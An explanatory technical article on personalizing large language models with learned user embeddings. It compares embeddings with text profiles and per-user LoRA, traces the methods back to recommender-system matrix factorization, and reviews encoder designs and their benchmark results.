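# Personalizing language models with learned user embeddings

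## Personalizing a language model with a learned embedding for each user

A user embedding is a short list of numbers that represents one person. Developers train it on that person's past behaviour or preferences and feed it into a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) with each of that person's requests. The aim is personalization, which *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines broadly as fitting a system's output to the preferences, needs and characteristics of a user or group of users.

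Suppose Ana and Ben both ask an assistant how a mortgage works. Ana wants a three-sentence summary, while Ben wants the repayment formula and a worked example. If their requests are worded identically and the model has no other information, it draws its answer from the same distribution for both, and no single answer will suit them both.

A system can store information about a user, Ana, in three places. The first is the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes, which can include a profile such as "prefers short answers, no formulas". The second is a user embedding, a set of numbers that the model takes as input but that don't correspond to actual words. The third is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, in which case Ana's requests run through a slightly different model from other users' requests.

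### What each option costs

At two bytes per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes, so a service with many users can't store a full copy for each one. Researchers who give each user separate weights therefore mostly use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a correction $BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 correction to it has only 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536.

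Two papers give figures for the resources that user embeddings require, and both used embeddings built on the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, counted tokens, the words and word fragments that a model takes in and produces. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, counted stored numbers and compared training times.

| | Added to each request | Stored for each user | Training for each user |
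|---|---|---|---|
| Text profile | 175 tokens for demographic facts; 581 with a written summary of preferences | A few hundred words | None, though another model has to write the summary |
| User embedding | 8 to 10 vectors, each taking the place of one token | About 32,000 numbers | About half the time of a private LoRA |
| Private LoRA | Nothing | About 4.2 million numbers | A separate training run |

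User embeddings take less storage than private LoRAs only when there are many users. Besides the embeddings, the system that Cao and colleagues built needs about 205 million numbers that all users share, so by simple arithmetic private LoRAs take less room until there are about fifty users. At 1,000 users, the embedding system is 5.7% of the LoRAs' size, but that figure leaves out the vector the system caches for every item in each user's history. With 1,000 users and 1,000 items each, the cache fills about 8.2 gigabytes, nearly as much as 1,000 private LoRAs would at the same precision.

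Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, fit only eight numbers, or 16 bytes, to each user. For 1,024 users, their system needs about 151 megabytes, nearly all of it shared, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for private LoRAs. They had evidence that so few numbers might be enough. Across four tasks, they extracted 32 common directions from one group of users' private LoRAs and checked how well these described the LoRAs of other users. The 32 directions captured 54% to 68% of the energy (roughly, the squared size) of the other users' LoRAs, while random directions captured under 1%. More than half of a private LoRA therefore lies in a small space that other users' LoRAs also occupy. The rest could be personal taste or noise from training on one person's few examples, and this measurement can't separate the two.

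### What deployed assistants do

Commercial assistants mostly describe the user in words. Kirk and colleagues observe that deployed systems typically put information about the user into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation, and the companies' own descriptions fit this. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones, much as it adds instructions the user has written. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant looks for such context only when it is likely to improve the response.

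The effect can be large. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), which describes how ChatGPT now compiles its memory in the background, gives the example of a user who wants help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the waterfront, Chinatown and the food halls, but with memory it suggests a day at the wildlife parks, restaurants that take reservations, and a hotel with strong air conditioning.

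Personalizing a model through text is also limited, because a model can take in only so much text at once. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, puts that limit at a million tokens for Google's Gemini 3 and notes that a person's emails and photos often exceed it by orders of magnitude. Gemini therefore has to search the data and put a selection in the prompt.

A practical advantage of text over a user embedding is that people can read it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes Claude's memory as a list of short files that the user can open, edit or delete. Venkatachary admits that Gemini may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them. A user can find and delete a mistaken line in a text profile, but not in an embedding. A text profile also works with later models, whereas an embedding is tied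 to the model that learned to use it.

### How numbers can stand in for words

A language model can accept a user embedding because it computes on vectors, which are lists of numbers. It first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector called the token embedding, whose values were set during training. In the Llama model above, this vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector using the others. A token's vector between two layers is called a hidden state, which Sui and colleagues write as $h_{\ell,t}$ for layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

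A language model can process vectors that don't come from its token table. A developer can place extra vectors among the token embeddings (a soft prompt) or add the user embedding to the hidden states in later layers. If the user embedding's size doesn't match that of the model's vectors, a small learned map called a projection converts it.

Many of these methods freeze the model, which means its weights stay fixed while training adjusts the parts around it. The training signal still passes backwards through the frozen layers, so the developer can work out how to change each number in the user embedding to make the right answer more probable. The same frozen model can then serve every user. Cao and colleagues, however, freeze the original weights but train a LoRA that all users share, and Kirk and colleagues trained the model and the embeddings together.

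### The general form

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, describe a personalized model as one that generates an answer from a prompt and information about the user. With the embedding written out, the general form is

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, e_u), \qquad e_u = f_\phi(H_u).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer. The language model $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible answer. The encoder $f_\phi$, a network with weights $\phi$, turns the history $H_u$ of user $u$ into the user embedding $e_u$, which may be one vector or several. Since $x$, $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the same for Ana and Ben, their answers can differ only through $e_u$, apart from random sampling.

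The other two options can be written in the same notation. Adding a text profile $s_u$ to the prompt gives $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_u, x)$. A private LoRA for each user changes the weights by $\Delta_u$, which gives $\pi_{\theta+\Delta_u}(\cdot \mid x)$.

Some methods replace the encoder with a table that holds one trainable embedding per user. Li and colleagues do this for preferences that users reveal only through their feedback. A table has no entry for a new user, which is known as the cold-start problem, so their model uses a generic embedding learned from all users. An encoder eases this problem because it can compute an embedding from a new user's short history without further training. With either approach, the hope is that people with similar preferences end up with similar embeddings, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026)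 argues they should, so that what the model learns from one person carries over to the others.

### Training on preferences

The history may consist of clicks, purchases or the user's own writing. It may also consist of preference comparisons, records that a given user preferred answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the same prompt. To learn from these, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer has a reward score $r$ and only the difference between scores matters:

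$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the chance of preferring either is 50%, and if one leads by a point, the chance of preferring it is 73%. The formula doesn't depend on the user. If half the people in the data prefer short answers, like Ana, and half prefer long ones, like Ben, the best-fitting scores are equal, and the model predicts a 50% chance for each answer even though the two groups have firm and opposite preferences. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) starts from this case and makes the score also depend on a vector for the user, $r(x, y, e_u)$ in the notation above.

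A developer can train a separate network to produce these scores and then train the language model to earn high ones. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate network. It treats the language model's own probabilities as the score, measured against a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before this stage of training, and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

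averaged over all comparisons, where $y_1$ is the preferred answer. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of $y_1$ relative to $y_2$, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far it may drift from the reference.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) works from scores instead of pairs. The model writes $G$ answers to one prompt, some scoring rule gives each a reward $R_i$, and training raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage

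$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. An answer counts as good only in comparison with the others in its group.

### Three families, and the charge against one of them

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) sorts personalization methods into three families. Inference-time methods, such as text profiles, change the text the model receives without changing the model. Representation-based methods learn user embeddings and feed them into the model's input or internal state. Optimization-level methods change the training objective, the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes, to account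 for differences in users' preferences.

Wang and colleagues, who work at Apple and propose a variant of GRPO of the optimization-level kind, grant that representation-based methods capture stable traits well. Their complaint is that these methods "still rely on a shared global training objective". Written out, such an objective is a single sum over all users and all their data:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi} \sum_u \sum_{(x,y) \in D_u} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f_\phi(H_u)),\, y\big),$$

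where $D_u$ is the training data from user $u$ and $\ell$ measures the model's error on one example. Ana's embedding marks her examples as hers, but she has no objective of her own. If Ben's kind supplies ten times the data, Ben's kind has ten times the weight in the sum.

Minimizing a loss summed over users can favor the majority in practice, because real encoders and models have limited capacity and most users supply little data. Under those conditions, improving the model for one group can make it worse for another, and training may reduce the loss more easily by fitting the majority than by making much use of the embedding. This problem does not follow from the formula alone. If the embeddings distinguished users perfectly and the model had unlimited capacity and data, minimizing the sum would also minimize each user's part of it.

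The families also overlap. Wang and colleagues classify the methods of Li and colleagues and of Poddar and colleagues as optimization, and both methods change the objective. Li and colleagues make the DPO loss depend on the user, while Poddar and colleagues add a term that keeps the inferred user vectors close to a fixed distribution. But both methods also learn user embeddings, the defining feature of the representation-based family. Other authors classify embedding methods differently. *Aplaud* (2026), a paper on per-user weights, lists them under "prompt-based personalization", presumably because the vectors often enter beside the prompt. Kirk and colleagues, who used the method of Li and colleagues in their experiment, call it weight-based.

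Some methods combine a user embedding with weights specific to that user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) uses a network that turns a user embedding into a complete LoRA in one pass, without a separate training run for each person. The system of Sui and colleagues combines shared LoRA-like pieces according to the user's history, then uses the eight-number code to shift the hidden states. Classifying such methods by family is less useful than asking in what form information about the user enters the model, and whose preferences the training objective counts and how heavily.

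## From recommender systems to language models

Recommender systems, which choose the films, products or videos to show each person, used learned user vectors long before language models did. Wang and colleagues trace the embedding methods for language models to a recommender that YouTube described in 2016. That system generalized a technique for predicting film ratings.

### Predicting missing ratings

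A film service can keep its users' ratings in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film.

| | Amadeus | Braveheart | Lethal Weapon | Sense and Sensibility | The Lion King |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | | | 4.5 | |
| Ben | | 4 | 5 | | |
| Cleo | 4.5 | | 2 | | |

Most cells are empty because no user has seen most of the films. MovieLens-1M, a public dataset that several of the papers below use, has about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users, so under 5% of its cells contain a rating. The service predicts the missing ratings and recommends the films with the highest predictions.

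*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes two ways to predict what a person will like. Content filtering uses outside information about films and users, such as genres or questionnaire answers. Collaborative filtering uses only past behaviour, and bases its predictions on the choices of people with similar records. Collaborative filtering is usually more accurate and can pick up tastes that are hard to describe, but it has no data on new users or films. A text profile is similar to content filtering, while user embeddings come from collaborative filtering.

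Matrix factorization is the form of collaborative filtering that produces vectors. It gives each user $u$ a vector $e_u$ and each film $i$ a vector $v_i$ of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted rating is the average rating $\mu$ plus the dot product of the two vectors, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + e_u \cdot v_i.$$

Suppose the average is 3.5, the user's vector is (1.2, −0.3) and the film's is (0.8, 0.5). The prediction is 3.5 + 1.2 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 3.5 + 0.96 − 0.15 = 4.31.

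In practice the formula also includes a correction for each film and each user. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than average, and Joe, a critical user, rates films 0.3 stars below average. The formula therefore predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars, before including any term for his particular tastes. These corrections account for much of the variation in ratings, so a recommender can predict ratings well while capturing little about how people's tastes differ.

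### Why similar users get similar vectors

Nobody chooses the numbers in the vectors. Training finds the ones that minimize the squared error over the set $K$ of filled cells, plus a penalty on large vectors:

$$\sum_{(u,i)\in K} \big(r_{ui} - \mu - e_u \cdot v_i\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \|e_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|v_i\|^2\Big).$$

The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, keeps the model from fitting a handful of ratings too closely. One way to solve the problem is to hold the film vectors fixed and compute the best user vectors, then hold those fixed and compute the best film vectors, and repeat. In the first of these steps, each user's vector has an exact solution:

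$$e_u = \Big(\sum_{i \in I_u} v_i v_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \sum_{i \in I_u} (r_{ui} - \mu)\, v_i,$$

where $I_u$ is the set of films that the user has rated and $I$ is the identity matrix. Only the films and the ratings enter this formula, so two users who gave the same films the same ratings get exactly the same vector. If their ratings differ slightly, so do their vectors. Take two films with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), an average of 3.5 and $\lambda = 1$. If Ana rates them 4.5 and 2.5, her vector is (0.5, −0.5). If Cleo rates them 4.5 and 3, hers is (0.5, −0.25).

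Ana and Cleo can have similar vectors without having rated the same films. If other people's ratings have given two war films nearly the same vector, and Ana likes one while Cleo likes the other, Ana's and Cleo's vectors will be close together. This is how one person's data improves the predictions for another.

In a cold start, when a user has no ratings, the formula gives them a vector of zeros, so the system recommends whatever most people rate highly. If the user has only a few ratings, the penalty still pulls the vector towards zero. To reduce the problem, Koren and colleagues add to the user's vector one vector for each item the person has bought or browsed and one for each known attribute, such as age group or zip code. Part of the user's vector then comes from their history, as it does with an encoder, instead of from a table entry.

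Users who rate more films have more influence on the result, because the loss has one term for each rating. With the film vectors fixed, Ben's ratings can't affect Ana's vector. But everyone's ratings shape the film vectors, and those of heavy users shape them most. Heavy users therefore largely determine which differences between films, and so which differences in taste, the vectors can represent.

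### YouTube's network

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) replaced the table of user vectors with a neural network. In its two-stage system, the first network computes the user vector and narrows millions of videos down to hundreds of candidates, and the second ranks those candidates using more detailed information.

According to The Morning Paper's summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), the network's inputs include the user's watch history, search history, location and demographic details. Each watched video has its own learned vector, and the network averages these so that a history of any length becomes a vector of fixed size. It splits past searches into single words and word pairs and averages their vectors in the same way. It then joins these averages to the remaining inputs and passes the result through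 several layers, the last of which outputs the user vector $e_u$.

Training treats recommendation as a classification problem with millions of classes, in which the network has to pick out the video that the user watched next. The probability of video $i$, in the form that del Río (2016), in the lecture slides *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations*, gives, is

$$P(i \mid u) = \frac{\exp(e_u \cdot v_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_u \cdot v_j)}.$$

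The model therefore still uses a dot product, and training adjusts the video vectors and the network together. If the user's identity were the only input, the network would be a form of matrix factorization. Because the network computes the user's vector from recent activity, it can update the vector after every video without retraining. The demographic inputs give it a reasonable starting point for someone who has watched nothing.

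The dot product also makes retrieval fast. YouTube can index the video vectors in advance and look up those with the largest dot products, without running the network once for each video. This works only if the score is computed from separate user and video vectors. *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations*, which describes a later retrieval system, explains that a network that combined user and video inputs from the start would have to process every pair.

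According to the study notes *Covington 2016*, YouTube's recommender system also took a fixed number of training examples from each user so that very active users would not dominate the loss. The training objective still summed over all users but weighted them more equally.

### Speaker embeddings

In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), a group working at Microsoft, added a vector for each person to a text generator. They wanted to fix a chatbot that contradicted itself. Without these vectors, a model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation said it lived in Los Angeles when asked where it lived, and in Madrid when asked which city it lived in. The training data mixed replies from many people, and the model had no way to distinguish between them.

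Their model was an LSTM, a network that writes one word at a time and carries a state vector forward from each word to the next. They gave every speaker an embedding and fed it in at each step, along with the previous state $h_{t-1}$ and the embedding $w_t$ of the latest word:

$$h_t = \text{LSTM}(h_{t-1}, w_t, e_u).$$

The speaker embeddings started as random numbers, and training adjusted them along with the rest of the network to reduce errors in predicting the next word. Speakers who write alike end up with similar embeddings, for much the same reason that users who rate films alike do. The paper gives the example of two people who sound British. If one of them has said in the training data that they live in the UK, the model becomes more likely to give the same answer for the other, who was never asked where they live.

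These embeddings represent the person the model imitates, whereas a personalized assistant needs an embedding of the person it is talking to. The paper also includes an experiment on scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory* that combines the two speakers' embeddings. The combined model sometimes addressed the right character by name, but its scores were about the same as with the speaker's embedding alone.

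The main test used 74,003 Twitter users, each with at least 60 conversational exchanges. The embeddings lowered perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, from 47.2 to 42.2. Human judges compared pairs of answers to related questions, such as which country and which city the speaker lives in. Excluding ties, they found the model with embeddings more consistent in 56.7% of cases. Li, Galley and colleagues call the gains "not spectacular". When asked for the hometowns of ten randomly chosen speakers, the model placed five in England, and the paper notes that the training data seemed to favor British users.

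Later results were mixed. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes an extension that can imitate a person without using any of that person's conversations. But *Dialogue History Matters!* (2021), which studies a chatbot that selects replies instead of writing them, reports that speaker embeddings brought little benefit for the extra resources they required, and its final model leaves them out.

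### Recommender vectors in a language model

When large language models arrived, researchers tried them as recommenders. A language model can infer a good deal about a film from its title, but not who tends to like it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023) point out in *CoLLM* that two items with similar descriptions may attract quite different people. Their system supplies the missing information by passing vectors from a conventional recommender to the language model.

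CoLLM first learns user and item vectors by matrix factorization or a similar method. A projection then maps each vector into the input space of Vicuna-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. The prompt contains a list of titles the user rated highly and a question about whether the user would enjoy a new title. It also includes the converted vectors for the user and the new title, placed among the words. The model outputs the probability of "Yes".

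The researchers first train a LoRA on the text alone, so that the model learns to make recommendations from titles. They then freeze the LoRA and train the projection, and in some versions the recommender too. They were concerned that training everything together would make the model depend on the vectors and do badly for new users, whose vectors contain little information.

The main measure is AUC, the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen item that wasn't liked. Random guessing gives 0.5. The researchers calculated AUC over all users' pooled ratings, and also calculated it separately for each user and averaged those scores.

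| | MovieLens, pooled | MovieLens, per user | Amazon books, pooled | Amazon books, per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 0.6482 | 0.6361 | 0.7134 | 0.5565 |
| Language model, text only | 0.7097 | 0.6818 | 0.7375 | 0.5983 |
| CoLLM with matrix factorization | 0.7295 | 0.6875 | 0.8109 | 0.6225 |

CoLLM does best in every column, but its lead over the text-only model is only about a third as large per user as in the pooled figures. A system can raise its pooled score by identifying people who like almost everything, while the per-user measure compares only items that the same person rated. Part of the vectors' contribution was therefore probably Joe's kind of correction, for a person's general generosity or strictness, rather than information about that person's taste. The experiment also adds item vectors along with user vectors, so these figures can't isolate the effect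 of the user vectors.

Much of the gain is also available without putting vectors into the language model. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues averaged the predictions of matrix factorization and the text-only model, pooled AUC reached 0.7239 for films and 0.7782 for books. These gains over the text-only model were 72% and 55% as large as CoLLM's. Giving each user and item a new trainable token in the language model, with no separate recommender, did worse than the text-only model on three of the four measures. CoLLM's vectors were useful because a recommender had already learned them from the whole table.

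In *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?*, Hossain, Feng and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the user vector by itself. In one task, their three-billion-weight model receives only the user's vector and has to name the next item. For Amazon beauty products, the right item was among its top five 5.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the best conventional recommender and 0.5% for the best model that received the user's ID number as text. An ID number is a weak form of text profile, though, because it doesn't describe the person. On MovieLens, the conventional recommender did better, with 3.0% against 2.1%. When they froze the language model and trained only the projections, the beauty figure was 3.2%.

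Other work does the opposite and uses language models to improve recommenders. *Representation Learning with Large Language Models for Recommendation* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) uses text written by a language model to improve the user and item vectors of an ordinary recommender, although Wang and colleagues cite it as an example of steering a language model with user representations. User-LLM, which they cite alongside it, does feed user embeddings into a language model.

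### CoLLM's successors

A projection can give a user vector the right size without making it resemble any input the language model was trained on. *FACE* (2025) argues that CoLLM's projected vectors drift away from the language model's token embeddings, so it represents the recommender's vectors as existing tokens instead.

*SAILRec* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vectors but trains them to lie near the embeddings of meaningful words. It uses three lists of 220 tags, one each for the style, emotion and ideology of films, with entries such as "nonlinear", "wistful" and "humanist". For each user, the system chooses one tag from each list by a weighted vote over the films in the user's history. The projection turns the user's matrix-factorization vector into three vectors, one for each kind of tag. Training pulls each vector towards the embedding of the user's tag of that kind and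 away from those of other users' tags.

SAILRec also controls how strongly the language model draws on these vectors. In each layer, attention weights determine how much information a token's vector takes in from each earlier token. Wu and colleagues found that a CoLLM-style model gave the recommender's vectors little attention in its early layers and more in later ones. They reinforced this pattern by subtracting 1 from the vectors' attention scores in the first 30% of layers and adding up to 2 in the last 20%. These changes multiply the vectors' attention weights by about 0.37 and up to 7.4, respectively, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

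SAILRec's pooled AUC was 0.7571 on MovieLens and 0.8393 on books, compared with 0.7137 and 0.7924 when the same researchers ran CoLLM. Per-user AUC was also higher than CoLLM's, rising from 0.6850 to 0.7410 for films and from 0.7197 to 0.7506 for books, so better predictions of which users tend to give high ratings can't explain the whole improvement. Alignment with the tags and item titles mattered most. Removing it lowered the pooled film AUC to 0.7322, while removing the attention changes lowered it only to 0.7546. That both changes helped suggests a projection alone isn't enough for a language model to make full use of a user vector.

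YouTube has also moved to a language model. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2025), its engineers describe adapting Gemini to retrieve and rank videos. They convert videos into tokens so that the model can read a watch history as a sequence alongside ordinary text, instead of relying on an average of it.

### What carried over

All these systems rely on patterns that users share. A vector learned from Ana's few ratings or messages is useful because data from thousands of other people have already determined what nearby vectors mean. Someone whose tastes are unlike anyone else's benefits much less.

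The cold-start problem carried over too, although language models make it less severe. In CoLLM's tests, the vectors clearly helped in "warm" cases, where both the user and the item had appeared at least three times in the training data. In the remaining "cold" cases, CoLLM did about as well as the text-only model, and both beat matrix factorization. SAILRec's advantage was also smaller for cold films. Predictions depend mostly on the text until there is enough data to make a user's vector informative.

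Popular items and heavy users also keep their influence. CoLLM's training loss, like matrix factorization's, has one term per rating, and it lacks the per-person limit that YouTube's has. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that pooling feedback in recommenders amplifies majority preferences. In *From Correctness to Preference*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train AI agents to suit individual users. They still start from collaborative-filtering vectors, but they try to remove this bias by splitting each user's vector into one part for real interests and another for conformity, the tendency to choose what is popular. They intend the interest part to give more weight to unpopular items. In the loss as printed, though, that weight is a separate term that doesn't depend on the vectors, so it can't affect how the vectors are trained. They also caution that splitting the vector doesn't guarantee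 a true separation.

### What changed

In matrix factorization, the effect of a user vector is easy to see. Multiplying it by every film vector gives a predicted rating for each film, and raising one entry of the user vector by 0.1 changes each prediction by 0.1 times the matching entry of that film's vector. When Koren and colleagues plotted films from the Netflix data, one direction ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious drama, and another from mainstream films to quirky independent ones.

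A language model provides no such list. The user vector passes through dozens of layers along with the prompt, and the same change to it may shorten one answer, alter the tone of another and leave a third unchanged. Researchers have to compare answers generated with and without the vector to find out what it does. CoLLM and SAILRec fall between the two kinds of system, since they still output a single probability for a single item. Even so, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can read SAILRec's user vectors as concepts, although training pulled them towards words.

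The move to language models also changed the unit of prediction from whole items to single tokens. *Token-level Collaborative Alignment for LLM-based Generative Recommendation* (2026) argues that a recommender's vectors therefore influence what the language model writes only indirectly. Its method converts the recommender's item scores into token probabilities and trains the language model to match them. This requires a fixed list of items to score.

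An assistant writes its answers instead of choosing them from such a list. Thousands of people may rate *Titanic*, but only one person may ever read a particular explanation of mortgages. In the film table, a system could find that Ana and Cleo were alike because they had rated the same films or closely related ones. To compare users by their responses to free text, it first has to work out which answers are similar.

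## Learning a user embedding from behaviour logs and written text

An encoder converts each user's record into a vector, so that records with similar content end up close together. It then passes one or more vectors to the language model. Encoders differ in the records they take in, the error they are trained to reduce, and the number of vectors they produce.

### Logged actions

A streaming service's log contains events but no sentences. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *USER-LLM*, describe a Google system that works directly from such logs. Each event has several features, such as a film's name, its genre and the user's rating. The system assigns an ID number to every possible value of each feature and learns a vector for each ID. To represent event $i$, it joins the three vectors end to end and projects the result to a shorter one:

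$$f_i = W\,\big[E_{\text{name}}(n_i);\ E_{\text{genre}}(g_i);\ E_{\text{rating}}(r_i)\big].$$

Because the rating is part of the input, giving *Titanic* five stars produces a different vector from giving it two.

A small transformer, the same type of network as a language model, then processes up to 50 of these vectors in order. It has six layers and works with vectors of 128 numbers. It produces one output vector per event, which can include information from that event and all earlier ones, so only the last vector can reflect the whole history.

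Before connecting the encoder to a language model, the researchers train it to predict the next event. With $M$ features and $L$ events, training minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{ML}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_m\big(x_{i+1,m}\mid f_1,\dots,f_i\big),$$

where $x_{i+1,m}$ is the value of feature $m$ in the next event and $p_m$ is the probability that the encoder gave it. The log itself supplies the right answers, as it did for YouTube's network.

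The researchers then connect the encoder to a small version of Google's PaLM 2 through cross-attention, layers that feed information from the user's vectors into the language model's hidden states. To measure what the first stage of training contributes, they also ran the second stage with encoders that started from random weights. The first four rows below give the share of users for whom the model's first answer was right. The last row gives ROUGE, which measures how many words the model's review shares with the one the user wrote.

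| | All parts trained: pretrained encoder | All parts trained: random start | Only projection trained: pretrained encoder | Only projection trained: random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, next film | 5.5% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| MovieLens, favorite genre | 78.7% | 77.8% | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| Google reviews, favorite category | 86.2% | 85.3% | 61.5% | 14.2% |
| Amazon, next product | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
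| Amazon, writing a review | 26.38 | 23.12 | 19.04 | 17.30 |

When the researchers trained all parts, pretraining clearly helped with predicting the next film, although another table in the paper puts the random start at 4.3%. It made little difference to predicting a user's favorite genre, which the paper defines as the most frequent one in their history, so that task is mostly counting. For predicting the next place in Google's reviews of local businesses, the score was 1.5% with or without pretraining. When the researchers froze the language model but kept training the encoder, the random start did slightly better at writing Amazon reviews, scoring 25.18 against 24.30. The paper's claim that pretraining helps on every task is therefore too strong.

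Pretraining the encoder matters far more if it stays fixed afterwards. With a fixed random encoder, the model predicted the favorite genre correctly for 48.4% of users. A second random encoder with a different design gave exactly the same score, so the model was probably predicting a common genre regardless of the vectors.

The second design has separate networks for users and items and normally compresses a user's history into one vector. With pretraining and all parts trained, it predicted the next film correctly 4.4% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the design that uses a sequence of vectors. The designs also differ in other ways, so the number of vectors may not explain the whole gap.

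An encoder that represents films by ID can learn about the ships and romance in *Titanic* only what it can infer from viewing patterns. It also has no vector for a film released after training.

### Text about films, and the user's own writing

An encoder that works from text can handle a new film, because it computes the film's vector from a description. *User Embedding Model for Personalized Language Prompting* (Doddapaneni, Sayana and colleagues, 2024) uses SentenceT5, an existing network that turns a passage into a vector reflecting its meaning. The paper's encoder, UEM, takes three of these vectors for each film in a user's history: one for the title and genres, one for the user's rating and one for the description. A three-layer transformer combines information across films, and a projection then produces one soft-prompt vector per film. Training adjusts UEM and the language model,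 a version of FlanT5, together.

The model has to name up to three genres the user likes and up to three the user dislikes. The researchers calculated these preferences from MovieLens ratings. *PERSOMA* (Hebert, Sayana and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same task with PaLM 2. It also started from SentenceT5 vectors, but compared several ways of converting them. The simplest is a small network that converts each film's vector separately. Another, a Perceiver, turns any number of films into 20 vectors.

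The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| | 5 films | 10 films | 50 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting genres, no language model | 0.177 | 0.181 | 0.168 |
| UEM, larger model | 0.215 | | 0.381 |
| PERSOMA, one vector per film | 0.278 | 0.316 | 0.569 |
| PERSOMA, 20 vectors | 0.256 | 0.281 | 0.371 |
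| Films as text, PaLM 2 | 0.285 | 0.335 | Too long |
| Films as text, larger LongT5 | | | 0.557 |

The abstract of the UEM paper reports gains of up to 0.21 and 0.25 over text prompting, but those figures match UEM's lead over the counting method, which scored 0.192 in that paper. With embeddings of 100 films, the smaller and larger UEM models scored 0.404 and 0.444. They beat models given five films as text by 0.13 and 0.18, but had 20 times as much history. When Doddapaneni and colleagues gave 50 films as text to LongT5, a model built for long inputs, it beat UEM by a wide margin. However, it needed nearly 16,000 tokens of input and four times the training time of a similar-sized FlanT5. In that experiment, embeddings required less computing but were less accurate.

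PERSOMA closed most of the gap. With 50 films, it scored 0.541 even when PaLM 2 was frozen, so training the small network was enough to produce vectors that the language model could use. The paper doesn't compare PERSOMA with LongT5, whose score with text was close to PERSOMA's best. The two studies used different language models, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

In both systems, the user contributes only the choice of films and the ratings. Persona-Plug, or PPlug, can also encode a person's own writing. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs*, tested it on LaMP, a benchmark whose tasks include writing a headline in the style of a particular journalist. PPlug turns each past record into a vector $h_i$ and the current request $x$ into another. It gives each record a weight $\alpha_i(x)$ according to its relevance to the request, and a projection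 turns the weighted sum into a single soft-prompt vector:

$$e_u(x) = \text{Proj}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, h_i\Big), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i(x) = 1.$$

The same journalist can have one embedding for a football story and another for an election story. According to *CARD* (2026), training adjusts only the request encoder, the projection and a general instruction vector, while the language model stays frozen. Training aims to reduce the model's error in predicting each next token of the user's actual text. Liu and colleagues report that PPlug significantly outperformed earlier methods on LaMP.

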